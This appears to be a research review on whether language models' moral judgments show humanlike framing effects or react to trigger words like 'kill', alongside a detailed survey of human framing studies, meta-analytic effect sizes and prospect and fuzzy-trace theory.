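# Humanlike framing effects and lexical shortcuts in the moral judgments of language models

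## Two explanations for a verdict that changes with wording

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a moral question differently depending on how the facts are worded. Psychologists have documented a similar effect in people for decades. Two explanations stand out for the effect in models. A model may reproduce a human habit of judgment that it acquired from human writing and feedback, or it may react to particular words, such as "kill", largely regardless of the meaning of the sentence around them.

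In a hypothetical example, a prompt describes a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. One version of the prompt adds, "Pulling the lever will save five people." The other adds, "Pulling the lever will kill one person." Both end with the question, "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The model answers yes to the version about saving and no to the version about killing.

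The example follows an experiment on people in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996). Half of the participants read dilemmas in a "Kill" wording, and the other half read the same dilemmas, with identical outcomes, in a "Save" wording. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) reports that people agreed more readily with pulling the lever under the "Save" wording, although they all knew that five would live and one would die. She also explains that anyone who judges an act wrong is committed to the same judgment about every case with the same morally relevant facts, including the same case reworded. The judgments "wrong" under one wording and "not wrong" under the other therefore contradict each other, and we can tell that at least one is mistaken without settling which moral theory is true.

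### How a prompt becomes a verdict

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) compare this to a die with billions of sides, on which likelier words take up more sides. The program rolls the die, adds the word to the text and starts again. Many current models write out some reasoning in the same way before they answer, so the verdict depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt.

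The model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's hidden state can reflect "lever", "five" and "kill" together. The model's answer comes from that last hidden state. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which the model may continue with "justified" or "wrong", and at this level its moral verdict is the word with the higher probability.

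Because the program draws the answer at random from these probabilities, the same question can get different answers. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two of OpenAI's 2024 models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and most of its other replies avoided a clear answer. At those rates, two runs of the same prompt would produce one yes and one no about a quarter of the time. The other model, o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, said yes in 99.2% of runs. A single yes to "save" and a single no to "kill" would therefore be weak evidence from GPT-4o that the wording changed the answer, but much stronger evidence from o1-mini.

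The *wording shift* is the probability of a given verdict under one wording minus its probability under the other. If a model says yes in 80 of 100 runs of the "save" version and in 35 of 100 runs of the "kill" version, the wording shift is 0.45. Researchers compare it with the *noise floor*, which is how often the model changes its verdict when they repeat the same prompt.

### How training could pass on human habits

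Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The model tends to replicate the most common patterns of word use in that text, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. People wrote much of the text, and it contains their moral judgments. If writers approve of an act when they call it saving five and condemn it when they call it killing one, a model that predicts their writing well has to continue the two descriptions differently. It would then show the human framing effect without anyone having intended it. But pretraining could also produce a cruder effect, because "kill" occurs near "wrong" in a great many sentences about murder, and a model could improve its predictions by learning that association alone.

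Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on example answers and on human ratings of its replies. These ratings can also pass human habits on to the model. Raters who like a reply that endorses "saving" and dislike one that endorses "killing" reward the model for responding to the wording, whether or not they notice that the facts are the same. Fine-tuning can also give the model habits that people lack. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models leaned towards answering "no" to moral questions in a way that human participants did not, and they suspect that chatbot fine-tuning causes this. According to PsyPost, their comparison found the bias in the chat-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but not in the version that was only pretrained.

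Other evidence gives more weight to pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models separately on each of two sets of instructions and answers, then scored the four resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, including framing. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, since a bias can begin in pretraining and change later. The fine-tuning varied instruction data, so the experiment offers little evidence about ratings. The models had 7 and 11 billion parameters, which is small today.

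### Framing effects and lexical shortcuts

A *wording effect* is any change in a verdict caused by a change in wording, whatever the explanation. A *framing effect* is a wording effect in which the two descriptions state the same morally relevant facts. For example, a model may approve of pulling a lever when the act is described as saving five people, but reject the same act when it is described as killing one. Each description is a *frame*.

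A *lexical shortcut* is a learned tendency to base the verdict on whether certain words are present, largely regardless of what the sentence means. These words are called *trigger words*. A model with a shortcut for "kill" would answer no to "Pulling the lever will kill one person", and might well do the same for "Pulling the lever will kill nobody".

"Framing effect" describes a pattern in the verdicts, and a lexical shortcut is one possible cause of it. The rival explanation is that the model has acquired the human framing effect and responds to the act as a gain or a loss, much as people do.

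Researchers look for the cause with *minimal pairs*, which are two texts that differ only in the feature being tested. In a *same-facts pair*, the wording differs but the morally relevant facts stay the same. For example, the outcome for 600 people at risk can be described as "200 will be saved" or "400 will die". In a *changed-facts pair*, a small edit changes the morally relevant facts but leaves most of the words in place. Schröder and colleagues made one by changing a single letter, so that a person who cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" instead does it "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), the edit raised people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48. The rating from a small version of GPT-4 only moved from −3.9 to −3.82, even though the instructions had warned that surprising words were not errors. This is consistent with a judgment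 based on the unchanged words, at least in a model that is now old.

Psychologists make the same distinction when they decide what counts as framing. In their meta-analysis of human studies, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) excluded any experiment that changed the facts between versions, for example by putting 5 workers on the track in one and 15 in the other.

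The lever example is a same-facts pair, and by itself it fits both explanations. A model that had picked up the human framing effect would say yes to "save" and no to "kill", because people lean that way. A model with a shortcut for "kill" would give the same answers, because the word occurs in only one version. The rewording both turned a gain into a loss and introduced the word "kill". Liga and colleagues describe the same difficulty in research on the internal components of models. Their prompt about stealing medicine concerns morality, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally", so a component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these. More prompts of the same kind would not show which. The two explanations predict different answers only when the wording suggests one answer and the facts support another, as in "kill nobody", so a good test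 has to include such cases.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) state a suspicion of this sort as the "vocabulary-trap hypothesis". It holds that incidental wording activates features that the model associates with some subject, and that these features change the verdict or its reasons even though the moral content is equivalent. They present it as a conjecture for others to test, since they observed one model's activity without intervening in it. The hypothesis concerns verdicts that change when they shouldn't, but a lexical shortcut can also keep a verdict the same when the facts have changed. The beard example shows how that might look.

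### Other candidates

Four more explanations compete with these two, and each could account for some changed verdicts.

- Reasonable inference. A speaker's choice of "kill" over "save" may convey something about the case, and a listener may sensibly take it into account. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, read some of their own results in this way: a change of narrator can alter the social context that a model infers. For human studies, McDonald and colleagues note a long dispute over whether supposedly equivalent frames carry equal information. If they do not, the lever pair is not strictly a same-facts pair.
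- Recall of a known experiment. The trolley problem is famous, and a model may reproduce the published result because the prompt resembles the published study. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, re-ran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented a routine task, and followed it in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly followed it either way. Bose adds that the name may simply have worked as an instruction to conform.
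- Answer-word bias. This is a preference for an answer such as "no" or "A" regardless of what the answer means. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an everyday case: a roommate needs help during an important call, and the model says "no" to leaving the call and also "no" to staying on it. Labels matter too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to a change as small as "(A)" and "(B)" in place of "Case 1" and "Case 2". The lever example avoids the problem of "no", because both versions end in the same question.
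- Random variation. The verdict may have changed only because the program drew again. van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured 4 to 13% self-disagreement when they repeated everyday dilemmas unchanged. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five more recent models, with and without reasoning, and saw the verdict vary across three repeats on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios.

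Madur also suggests that rewording often leaves a verdict unchanged. Each of the five models gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. Ten pairs give only a rough estimate, and an ordinary paraphrase is a milder change than swapping "save" for "kill". Still, researchers should show that a given model's verdict changes before they try to explain why.

### What "humanlike" can mean

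Calling a model's wording effect humanlike can be a weak claim or a very strong one. The weakest version is that the model's verdict shifts in the same direction as people's verdicts. A lexical shortcut tied to the word "kill" would easily produce that shift too, so a match in direction does little to show which explanation is right.

A stronger claim is that the effect is the same size in models as in humans. Cheung and colleagues found that models shared the human preference for inaction over action but showed it more strongly. Comparing sizes also takes some care. McDonald and colleagues estimated the human framing effect at roughly a quarter to half of a standard deviation, mostly from studies that showed each person only one frame. The human figure is therefore a difference between groups of people, who vary among themselves, whereas a model's wording shift is a difference between two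 probabilities in one system.

The effect may also have the same *boundary conditions*, the circumstances in which the human framing effect is known to shrink, vanish or reverse. A model that shares the human effect should change in the same circumstances. Conformity in gpt-oss-120B fails a comparable test. People in Asch-type experiments go along with the group in about 37% of critical trials without being told that conformity is under study, but the model did so only when the prompt named the experiment. Bose had planned to combine direction and size into a single replication score, but dropped the score because it hid differences of this kind.

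Matching verdicts cannot establish the strongest claim, that the same underlying process produces the verdict in people and in models. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models and two groups of people rate a physician who either reported fraudulent billing or kept silent. Both the people and the models rated the physician's character higher when the physician reported the fraud. But reporting barely changed people's ratings of the physician's wish to help others (−0.01 on a six-point scale), while it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. These motive ratings are still only answers, and Wu and Dreher caution that they do not reveal the computation behind them.

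The two main explanations can also overlap, because people may react to words too. *It's not right but it's permitted* cites earlier work finding that a highly emotional tone has a significant but subtle effect on how wrong people believe an act to be. Part of the human response to the lever may be a response to the word "kill". A model that learned this response from human text would be both humanlike and word-driven. The question would then be how much the word still affects the model's judgment when the rest of the sentence cancels it. People who react to "kill" can still be expected to notice the "nobody" in "kill nobody".

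## How far wording changes human moral judgments

To judge whether a model's response to wording is humanlike, we need to know how much wording affects people. Psychologists have measured this since 1981, with widely varying results. In the most famous experiment, the majority answer changed with the wording, but in some later experiments the wording made no detectable difference. Most studies gave each wording to a different group, so they don't show how many individuals would have changed their answer.

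### Lives saved and lives lost

The standard example is the *disease problem* from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. People chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first, and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would under the second.

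McDonald and colleagues recount that 72% of the first group favoured the sure programme, compared with 22% of the second group, even though both versions offered the same sure programme and the same gamble. This difference of 50 percentage points is the human counterpart of a wording shift of 0.50.

The disease problem is an awkward measure of moral judgment, though. Participants said which programme they favoured, and favouring a policy is different from judging it morally right. Demaree-Cotton left the experiment out of her survey for this reason, and observes that general preference questions seem to produce larger effects than questions about morality. Participants also chose between a certainty and a gamble, so their answers may partly reflect their attitude to risk.

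Petrinovich and O'Neill's "Kill" and "Save" trolley wordings involved no gamble and still produced a strong effect. But they too asked for a decision, and Demaree-Cotton also excluded their study. Later results are mixed. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports an experiment on the classic trolley dilemma in which the choices of 1,040 participants did not differ significantly between framings.

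*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, reports a tighter test. In its story, Carl stands on a pier and sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can divert the shark by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman who is swimming in between. All participants read the same story, which contained both "save" and "kill", and then rated their agreement with the claim that Carl should make the noises. For half of them, the claim ended by mentioning that the five swimmers would be saved, and for the other half, that the fisherman would be killed. The ending significantly changed the ratings of lay people, but not those of moral philosophers. A single clause can therefore change lay people's judgments even when they have just read about both outcomes.

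### Order, person and the words of the question

Many researchers also count the order in which cases are presented as a kind of frame. This differs from a wording effect because each case keeps its wording, but much of the debate about the reliability of moral judgment relies on order effects.

Demaree-Cotton describes an example from Haidt and Baron (1996). Nick is selling a car that has done 40,000 miles, and he knows that a third of the cars made in the same year break down at 50,000. When the buyer, Kathy, asks which year's cars were defective, he lies. Participants rated his conduct in three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Half began with the stranger and half with the friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend. In the same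 series of experiments, 80% of participants judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission when the omission came first, compared with 50% when the act came first.

The order in which people read moral dilemmas affects their judgments of some cases but has little effect on others. In a study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), 94% of people found it acceptable to pull the lever when they read that case first. Only 78% did when they had first read the footbridge case, in which someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Approval of pushing the man hardly depended on order, at 46% and 48%. Petrinovich and O'Neill also found that order affected answers in a series built from a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

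Moral judgments can also depend on whether the person acting in the story is "you" or a named character. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) found that 65% of people thought it permissible for "you" to divert the trolley, and 90% thought it permissible for "John". Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a case in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said that "you" were obliged to shoot and 53% said that "Jim" was. The difference was reversed among philosophers, at 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim".

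These results now look less secure. Horvath and Wiegmann tested the change of grammatical person in a larger study and found no significant effect in either philosophers or lay people. They suspect the effect does not exist and mention another failed replication. Demaree-Cotton adds that the two versions may not present the same facts. Readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities but nothing about Jim's, so they may reasonably judge the two cases differently.

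The wording of the question can also affect judgments. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, participants judged 15 short stories using one of four adjectives: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than to call it forbidden or blameworthy. This is a wording effect but not a framing effect, because the adjectives differ in meaning. Someone can think an act was wrong without blaming the person who did it, and not contradict themselves. Comparisons between people and a model therefore have to use the same adjective for both.

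A euphemism replaces a word with a milder one, as when someone writes that a vet "put down" a dog instead of "killed" it. The change need not present a loss as a gain, as replacing "die" with "saved" does, so we can't use effect sizes for those words to estimate how far a euphemism would shift a moral judgment. A euphemism can also change what readers think happened, since "put down" suggests that the death was painless and that there was a reason for it.

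### The average effect in 146 experiments

The broadest estimate of how much wording changes people's moral judgments comes from a meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. McDonald and colleagues searched three databases of research literature and found 3,613 articles. The 109 that met their criteria contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants.

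McDonald and colleagues included only experiments that described a moral scenario once in positive terms, such as lives saved, and once in negative terms, such as lives lost. Both versions had to have the same expected value, for example the same average number of survivors. The scenarios could concern harm, fairness, dishonesty, social duties or purity. McDonald and colleagues left out economic games in which participants acted instead of judging, medical decisions that affected only the participant, and studies that changed people's mood. They also excluded order effects, because they were studying only positive and negative wording.

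They expressed every result as Cohen's d, a measure of the difference between two groups relative to the spread of answers within them:

d = (mean under one frame − mean under the other) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average, and "pooled" means that it combines the spread from both groups. If people rate an act on a seven-point scale and the pooled standard deviation is 1.5, a d of 0.50 means that the average ratings under the two frames differ by 0.75 points. By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

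In experiments that showed each frame to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). A positive value means that people leaned towards the sure option under "saved" and the gamble under "die", as in the original disease problem. Trolley cases involve no uncertainty, so McDonald and colleagues counted sacrificing one person to save several as the counterpart of the sure option.

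For yes-or-no answers, d is easier to picture as percentages. A common conversion calculates d by multiplying the difference between the two groups' log odds of a "yes" by about 0.55. If opinion is evenly divided overall, a d of 0.50 corresponds to about 61% saying yes under one frame and 39% under the other. The original disease problem, with 72% and 22%, has a d of about 1.2. That is more than twice the average, so a model that matched it would show a much larger effect than people usually do.

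#### What changes the size of the effect

McDonald and colleagues then tested whether the effect depended on the scenario or the participants. Only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | d in each group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original / modified disease problem | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
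| Human lives at risk / no human lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| Online / in person | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

Too few studies reported gender to test its effect. Most of the scenarios contained a choice between a certainty and a gamble, so it was also not possible to test whether the framing effect depends on having such a choice.

The average also mostly reflects one scenario, the disease problem. The comparison of scenarios covered 243 effect sizes, since some experiments contributed several. About 85% came from the disease problem, with 116 from the original and 91 from modified versions that had, for instance, a different catastrophe or number of lives. Only 36 came from other scenarios, including the trolley problem. If we weight every effect size equally, the published averages imply a d of roughly 0.3 for those 36. This estimate is crude,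 because the meta-analysis gives some studies more weight than others, but it suggests that 0.50 is too high a benchmark for a model's verdicts on other dilemmas.

The inclusion rules also seem inconsistent with this mix. McDonald and colleagues say they excluded studies that asked for a choice or preference instead of a moral judgment, but the disease problem, which supplies most of the data, asks people which programme they would favour. Anyone who shares Demaree-Cotton's view that stating a preference and making a moral judgment are different tasks will doubt how far the average applies to verdicts such as "permissible" and "wrong".

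The results also varied far more than chance would explain. McDonald and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.50, about 95% of them would lie between −0.1 and 1.1. Wording would then have no effect or a slightly reversed one in some scenarios, and an effect as large as in the original disease problem in others, so a model's result on one dilemma is best compared with human answers to the same dilemma.

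#### Missing studies

Journals are more likely to publish striking results than weak ones, which can inflate the average effect across published studies. McDonald and colleagues found signs of this problem. Results from small experiments vary widely, so they should fall on both sides of the true effect, but few small experiments in this literature reported weak effects. Many results also clustered right at the threshold for statistical significance. The researchers suspect that journals rejected weaker results, or that experimenters adjusted their analyses until the results crossed the threshold.

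To correct for this, they used trim and fill, which adds hypothetical studies until the results are symmetrical around the average. It added 93 studies, and the average fell to d = 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28), or about 55% against 45% by the same conversion as before. The correction assumes that missing studies caused the lopsided pattern, but real differences between small and large experiments could also produce some of it. Still, the drop is large enough that a comparison with models should use both figures.

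In nineteen articles in the meta-analysis, the same people saw both frames. The average effect in these articles was d = 0.67, but this does not mean the effect was stronger. Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, which is usually smaller when each person's two answers are similar. For example, if the two answers correlate at 0.7, an average change that gives d = 0.50 between groups gives about d = 0.65 within people.

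### Philosophers and lay people

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that, in the scenarios they tested, framing and order affected philosophers as much as other people, even philosophers with a high level of expertise in the issues in question. This is evidence against the idea that framing effects come from careless or untrained thinking, which should be less common among moral philosophers.

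Horvath and Wiegmann widened the test to five effects. To the shark story and the change of person, they added a version of the disease problem, a case about how people group costs together and a case with an irrelevant extra option. They randomly assigned philosophers and lay people to wordings expected to either raise or lower agreement. Across all five scenarios, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

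The disease problem produced the biggest effect, and the only one significant in philosophers by the usual standard. Lay people also showed a significant effect in the shark story. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a genuine advantage for philosophers. The evidence is thin, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ. The researchers acknowledge that correcting for multiple tests would make the shark result non-significant, though they expect it to replicate.

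These findings make it harder to dismiss the human framing effect as a beginner's mistake. Experts also prefer the sure option when the options are described with the word "saved", so a model trained largely on expert writing could still learn that preference.

### Does framing make moral judgments unreliable?

Philosophers disagree about what these effects mean for moral intuitions, which in this debate are moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects undermine these intuitions. He reasoned that if we ought to know an intuition arose in circumstances where intuitions are unreliable, we need independent support before we can rely on it. He also argued that framing makes intuitions unreliable in many circumstances and that we ought to know this, so we cannot rely on our intuitions in those circumstances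 without further argument.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument but disputes the rest. Nobody expects eyesight or memory to be perfectly reliable, so the existence of framing effects does not by itself show that moral judgments are unreliable. Sinnott-Armstrong would have to show that a frame is likely to determine what someone believes. He says a 45% chance of error would clearly be too high, but according to Demaree-Cotton he never works out the actual chance.

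She uses the difference between groups to estimate how many judgments would change. In the car sale, 88% of one group and 66% of the other judged the lie to a friend to be worse. She concludes from this 22-point difference that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78% would have answered the same. She repeats this for every significant effect in her survey and estimates that, on average, about 80% of judgments would stay the same under a different frame. She considers this good enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

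McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that she left out many published studies. The two sides use almost entirely different evidence. McDonald and colleagues describe her survey as mainly about positive and negative framing, but every effect in her table comes from the order of cases or from a change of person. We can therefore infer little about "save" and "kill" from her 80%, or about order from the average of 0.50.

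#### How many people would switch

They also object that a difference between two groups can understate the share of people who would change their answer, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

The car sale shows how much this can matter. Assume that each person has a settled answer for each order, and that the two groups are alike apart from the order. There are then four kinds of people. Some would judge the lie to a friend worse in both orders, some in neither, some only when the stranger came first and some only when the friend came first. Many different mixtures of the four would produce 88% and 66%. These are the extremes:

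| Is the lie to a friend worse? | Fewest switches | Most switches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in both orders | 66% | 54% |
| Yes only with the stranger first | 22% | 34% |
| Yes only with the friend first | 0% | 12% |
| No in both orders | 12% | 0% |
| **Would switch** | **22%** | **46%** |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 88%, and the first and third to 66%. The share who would say yes only with the friend first cannot exceed 12%, because only 12% said no with the stranger first. The share who would switch is therefore between 22% and 46%, and the share who would give the same answer is between 54% and 78%. Demaree-Cotton's figure is the most favourable the data allow. It assumes, as she mentions in an aside, that nobody switches against the general trend.

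If the shares saying yes in the two groups are *p* and *q*, the share of people who would switch is at least the difference between *p* and *q* and at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. For the disease problem, the range is 50% to 94%. For the footbridge case, where order seemed to make no difference (46% and 48%), it is 2% to 94%. The percentages alone cannot rule out that nearly everyone switched and the two directions almost cancelled, though that would be strange. Finding no difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that individuals are consistent.

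The study of "you" and "Jim" shows how opposite effects could cancel out. Support for an obligation to shoot was 34 points higher for "Jim" among lay people, but 27 points lower among philosophers. In a sample with equal numbers of each, support would have been 27.5% for "you" and 31% for "Jim", and researchers might have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. The original figures may be unreliable, since Horvath and Wiegmann found no effect of changing the person. Even so, averaging can hide opposite shifts in any two subgroups, or in a model whose verdicts move towards "yes" on some dilemmas and towards "no" on others.

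Sinnott-Armstrong's line of 45% concerns the chance of error, so it can't be compared directly with the share of people who switch answers in the car sale, which has an upper limit of 46%. A person who switches between two contradictory answers is wrong in only one of the two orders. If both orders are equally common, switching guarantees an average error rate of only half the share who switch, or 11% to 23%. The true error rate could be higher, because people can also be wrong in both orders. Andow (2016) makes this point against Demaree-Cotton in *Reliable but not home free?*, arguing that consistency is not the same as reliability because someone can give the wrong answer every time.

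#### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can narrow the range by showing both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, arguing that separate groups alone cannot reveal how widespread the effects are. They conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. They also describe all earlier work as using separate groups, which seems inconsistent with the 19 articles that McDonald and colleagues found.

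In an experiment reported in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and their two ratings differed in 62% of the pairs. This figure is not comparable to the 22% to 46% for the car sale, because a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as an inconsistency here, although the person is still on the same side. The average gap between the paired ratings was only about one point, and some of that gap is probably random variation, since people may not repeat their exact rating even when they see an identical question.

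When the participants were then given a chance to reconsider, they fully resolved 46% of the inconsistencies. They did better when both cases appeared on one screen than when they saw the cases separately again. The researchers conclude that inconsistent first answers are not enough to dismiss people's moral judgments as unreliable. The finding also complicates studies that show people both frames, because participants who notice the match may adjust their second answer to fit the first. Such studies could then underestimate how often people would switch if they saw each version on its own.

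#### Strength as well as direction

Andow grants, for the sake of argument, that most people would keep the same verdict under another frame, but he thinks framing is still a problem because it can change how strongly they hold that verdict. Suppose the average rating on a six-point agreement scale is 1.2 under one frame and 2.5 under the other. Most people disagree in both cases, but much more firmly in the first, and a count of changed verdicts would not show that difference.

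The strength of a moral intuition matters because moral reasoning often involves weighing one intuition against another. In Andow's example, John and Jane both think it wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement, and both think the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, while Jane feels the opposite. They are likely to support different benefits systems even though they agree on both points. A frame that temporarily weakened one of these intuitions could have a lasting influence if it affected which arguments a person found convincing at the time.

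Andow finds sizeable effects of this kind in the studies that Demaree-Cotton used. In a variant of the trolley problem where the side track loops back towards the five people, average agreement that diverting the trolley is permissible was 3.82 on a six-point scale after the standard lever case and 3.10 after a case about pushing someone. In another study, by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), order effects ranged from d = 0.74 to d = 0.95, well above the average that McDonald and colleagues found for positive and negative wording. But only 25 people saw each order, and Demaree-Cotton warns against relying on such a small sample.

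Better measurements cannot settle all of the disagreement. McDonald and colleagues point out that how much unreliability is acceptable depends on the stakes. An error rate that is harmless in a classroom exercise may be far too high for a decision about a patient's treatment. Demaree-Cotton admits that her sense of where to draw the line is not very strong.

People may often have no settled moral judgment for a frame to distort. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgments can fully reverse when people express them through a different task, and took this as support for the view that people sometimes construct such judgments on the spot. Kahneman suggested something similar about framing when he wrote that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". The lecture notes *Framing Effects* quote this remark and conclude that there is not yet enough evidence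 to decide whether it is true of ethical judgments in general. If it is, a person's answers to the "save" and "kill" wordings are equally genuine, and a model that imitates people has no single human verdict to learn.

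## Why wording affects people, and when it stops doing so

Psychologists have several explanations for the human framing effect, and most of them imply that a particular change to the text should weaken it. Researchers have tried many such changes on the disease problem, in which most people chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. The results show when the effect holds in people and can be compared with results from models, though nearly all of them concern preferences rather than moral verdicts.

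### Gains and losses around a reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with *prospect theory*, their account of how people choose between risks. It assumes that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. The wording "200 people will be saved" makes it natural to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "400 people will die" makes it natural to start from everyone being alive and count each death as a loss.

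The theory also assumes that each further life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people then seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems less bad than 400 certain deaths. People therefore take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss.

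Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, where *x* is the number of lives gained or lost:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

If we take the probabilities at face value, the sure programme is worth about 106 in the gain frame and the gamble about 93. In the loss frame, the sure programme is worth about −439 and the gamble about −418. The factor of 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. It multiplies the values of both programmes in the loss frame, so it doesn't affect which one is preferred. The preference comes from the exponent of 0.88, which makes each additional life count for less.

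An outcome of zero has a value of zero in these formulas. The gamble's value in the gain frame is ⅓ × v(600) + ⅔ × v(0), so the second term adds nothing. Prospect theory therefore implies that deleting the words "a two-in-three chance that nobody will be saved" would not change the framing effect.

### "Some saved" and "none saved"

*Fuzzy-trace theory*, which Reyna and Brainerd introduced in 1991, predicts that deleting those words will remove the effect. In this theory, people rely on the *gist* of the information, the simplest version that still lets them tell the options apart. In the gain frame, the sure programme becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will be saved". People choose the sure programme because it avoids the possibility that nobody is saved. In the loss frame, the options become "some people will die" and "some people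 will die or nobody will die", so people choose the gamble for the chance that nobody dies.

If the description of the gamble omits the zero outcome, both programmes reduce to "some saved" in one frame and "some die" in the other, so people have no reason to prefer either. If it includes only the zero outcome, people are left with just the contrast between some and none, and the framing effect should grow.

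Kühberger and Tanner tested these predictions in 2010 with 558 people from the United States and Europe. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,119 Chinese participants, using environmental problems such as polluted drinking water. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) included the same conditions in a larger experiment, which gave 1,697 American adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often participants chose the gamble, first in the gain frame and then in the loss frame.

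| Outcomes the gamble mentions | Kühberger and Tanner | Zhou and colleagues | DeKay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% / 61% | 44% / 65% | 24% / 48% |
| Only the non-zero outcome | 52% / 48% | 57% / 54% | 37% / 30% |
| Only the zero outcome | 23% / 78% | 31% / 76% | 11% / 82% |

All three studies show the pattern that fuzzy-trace theory predicts. The usual framing effect disappears or reverses slightly when the description omits the zero outcome, and grows much larger when the description gives only the zero outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the simple arithmetic of prospect theory, but it does not refute the idea of a reference point because, as DeKay points out, prospect theory does not specify what people infer from an incomplete description. Someone who reads only about "a one-in-three chance that 600 people will be saved" has to guess what happens otherwise, and may imagine that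 a few people survive.

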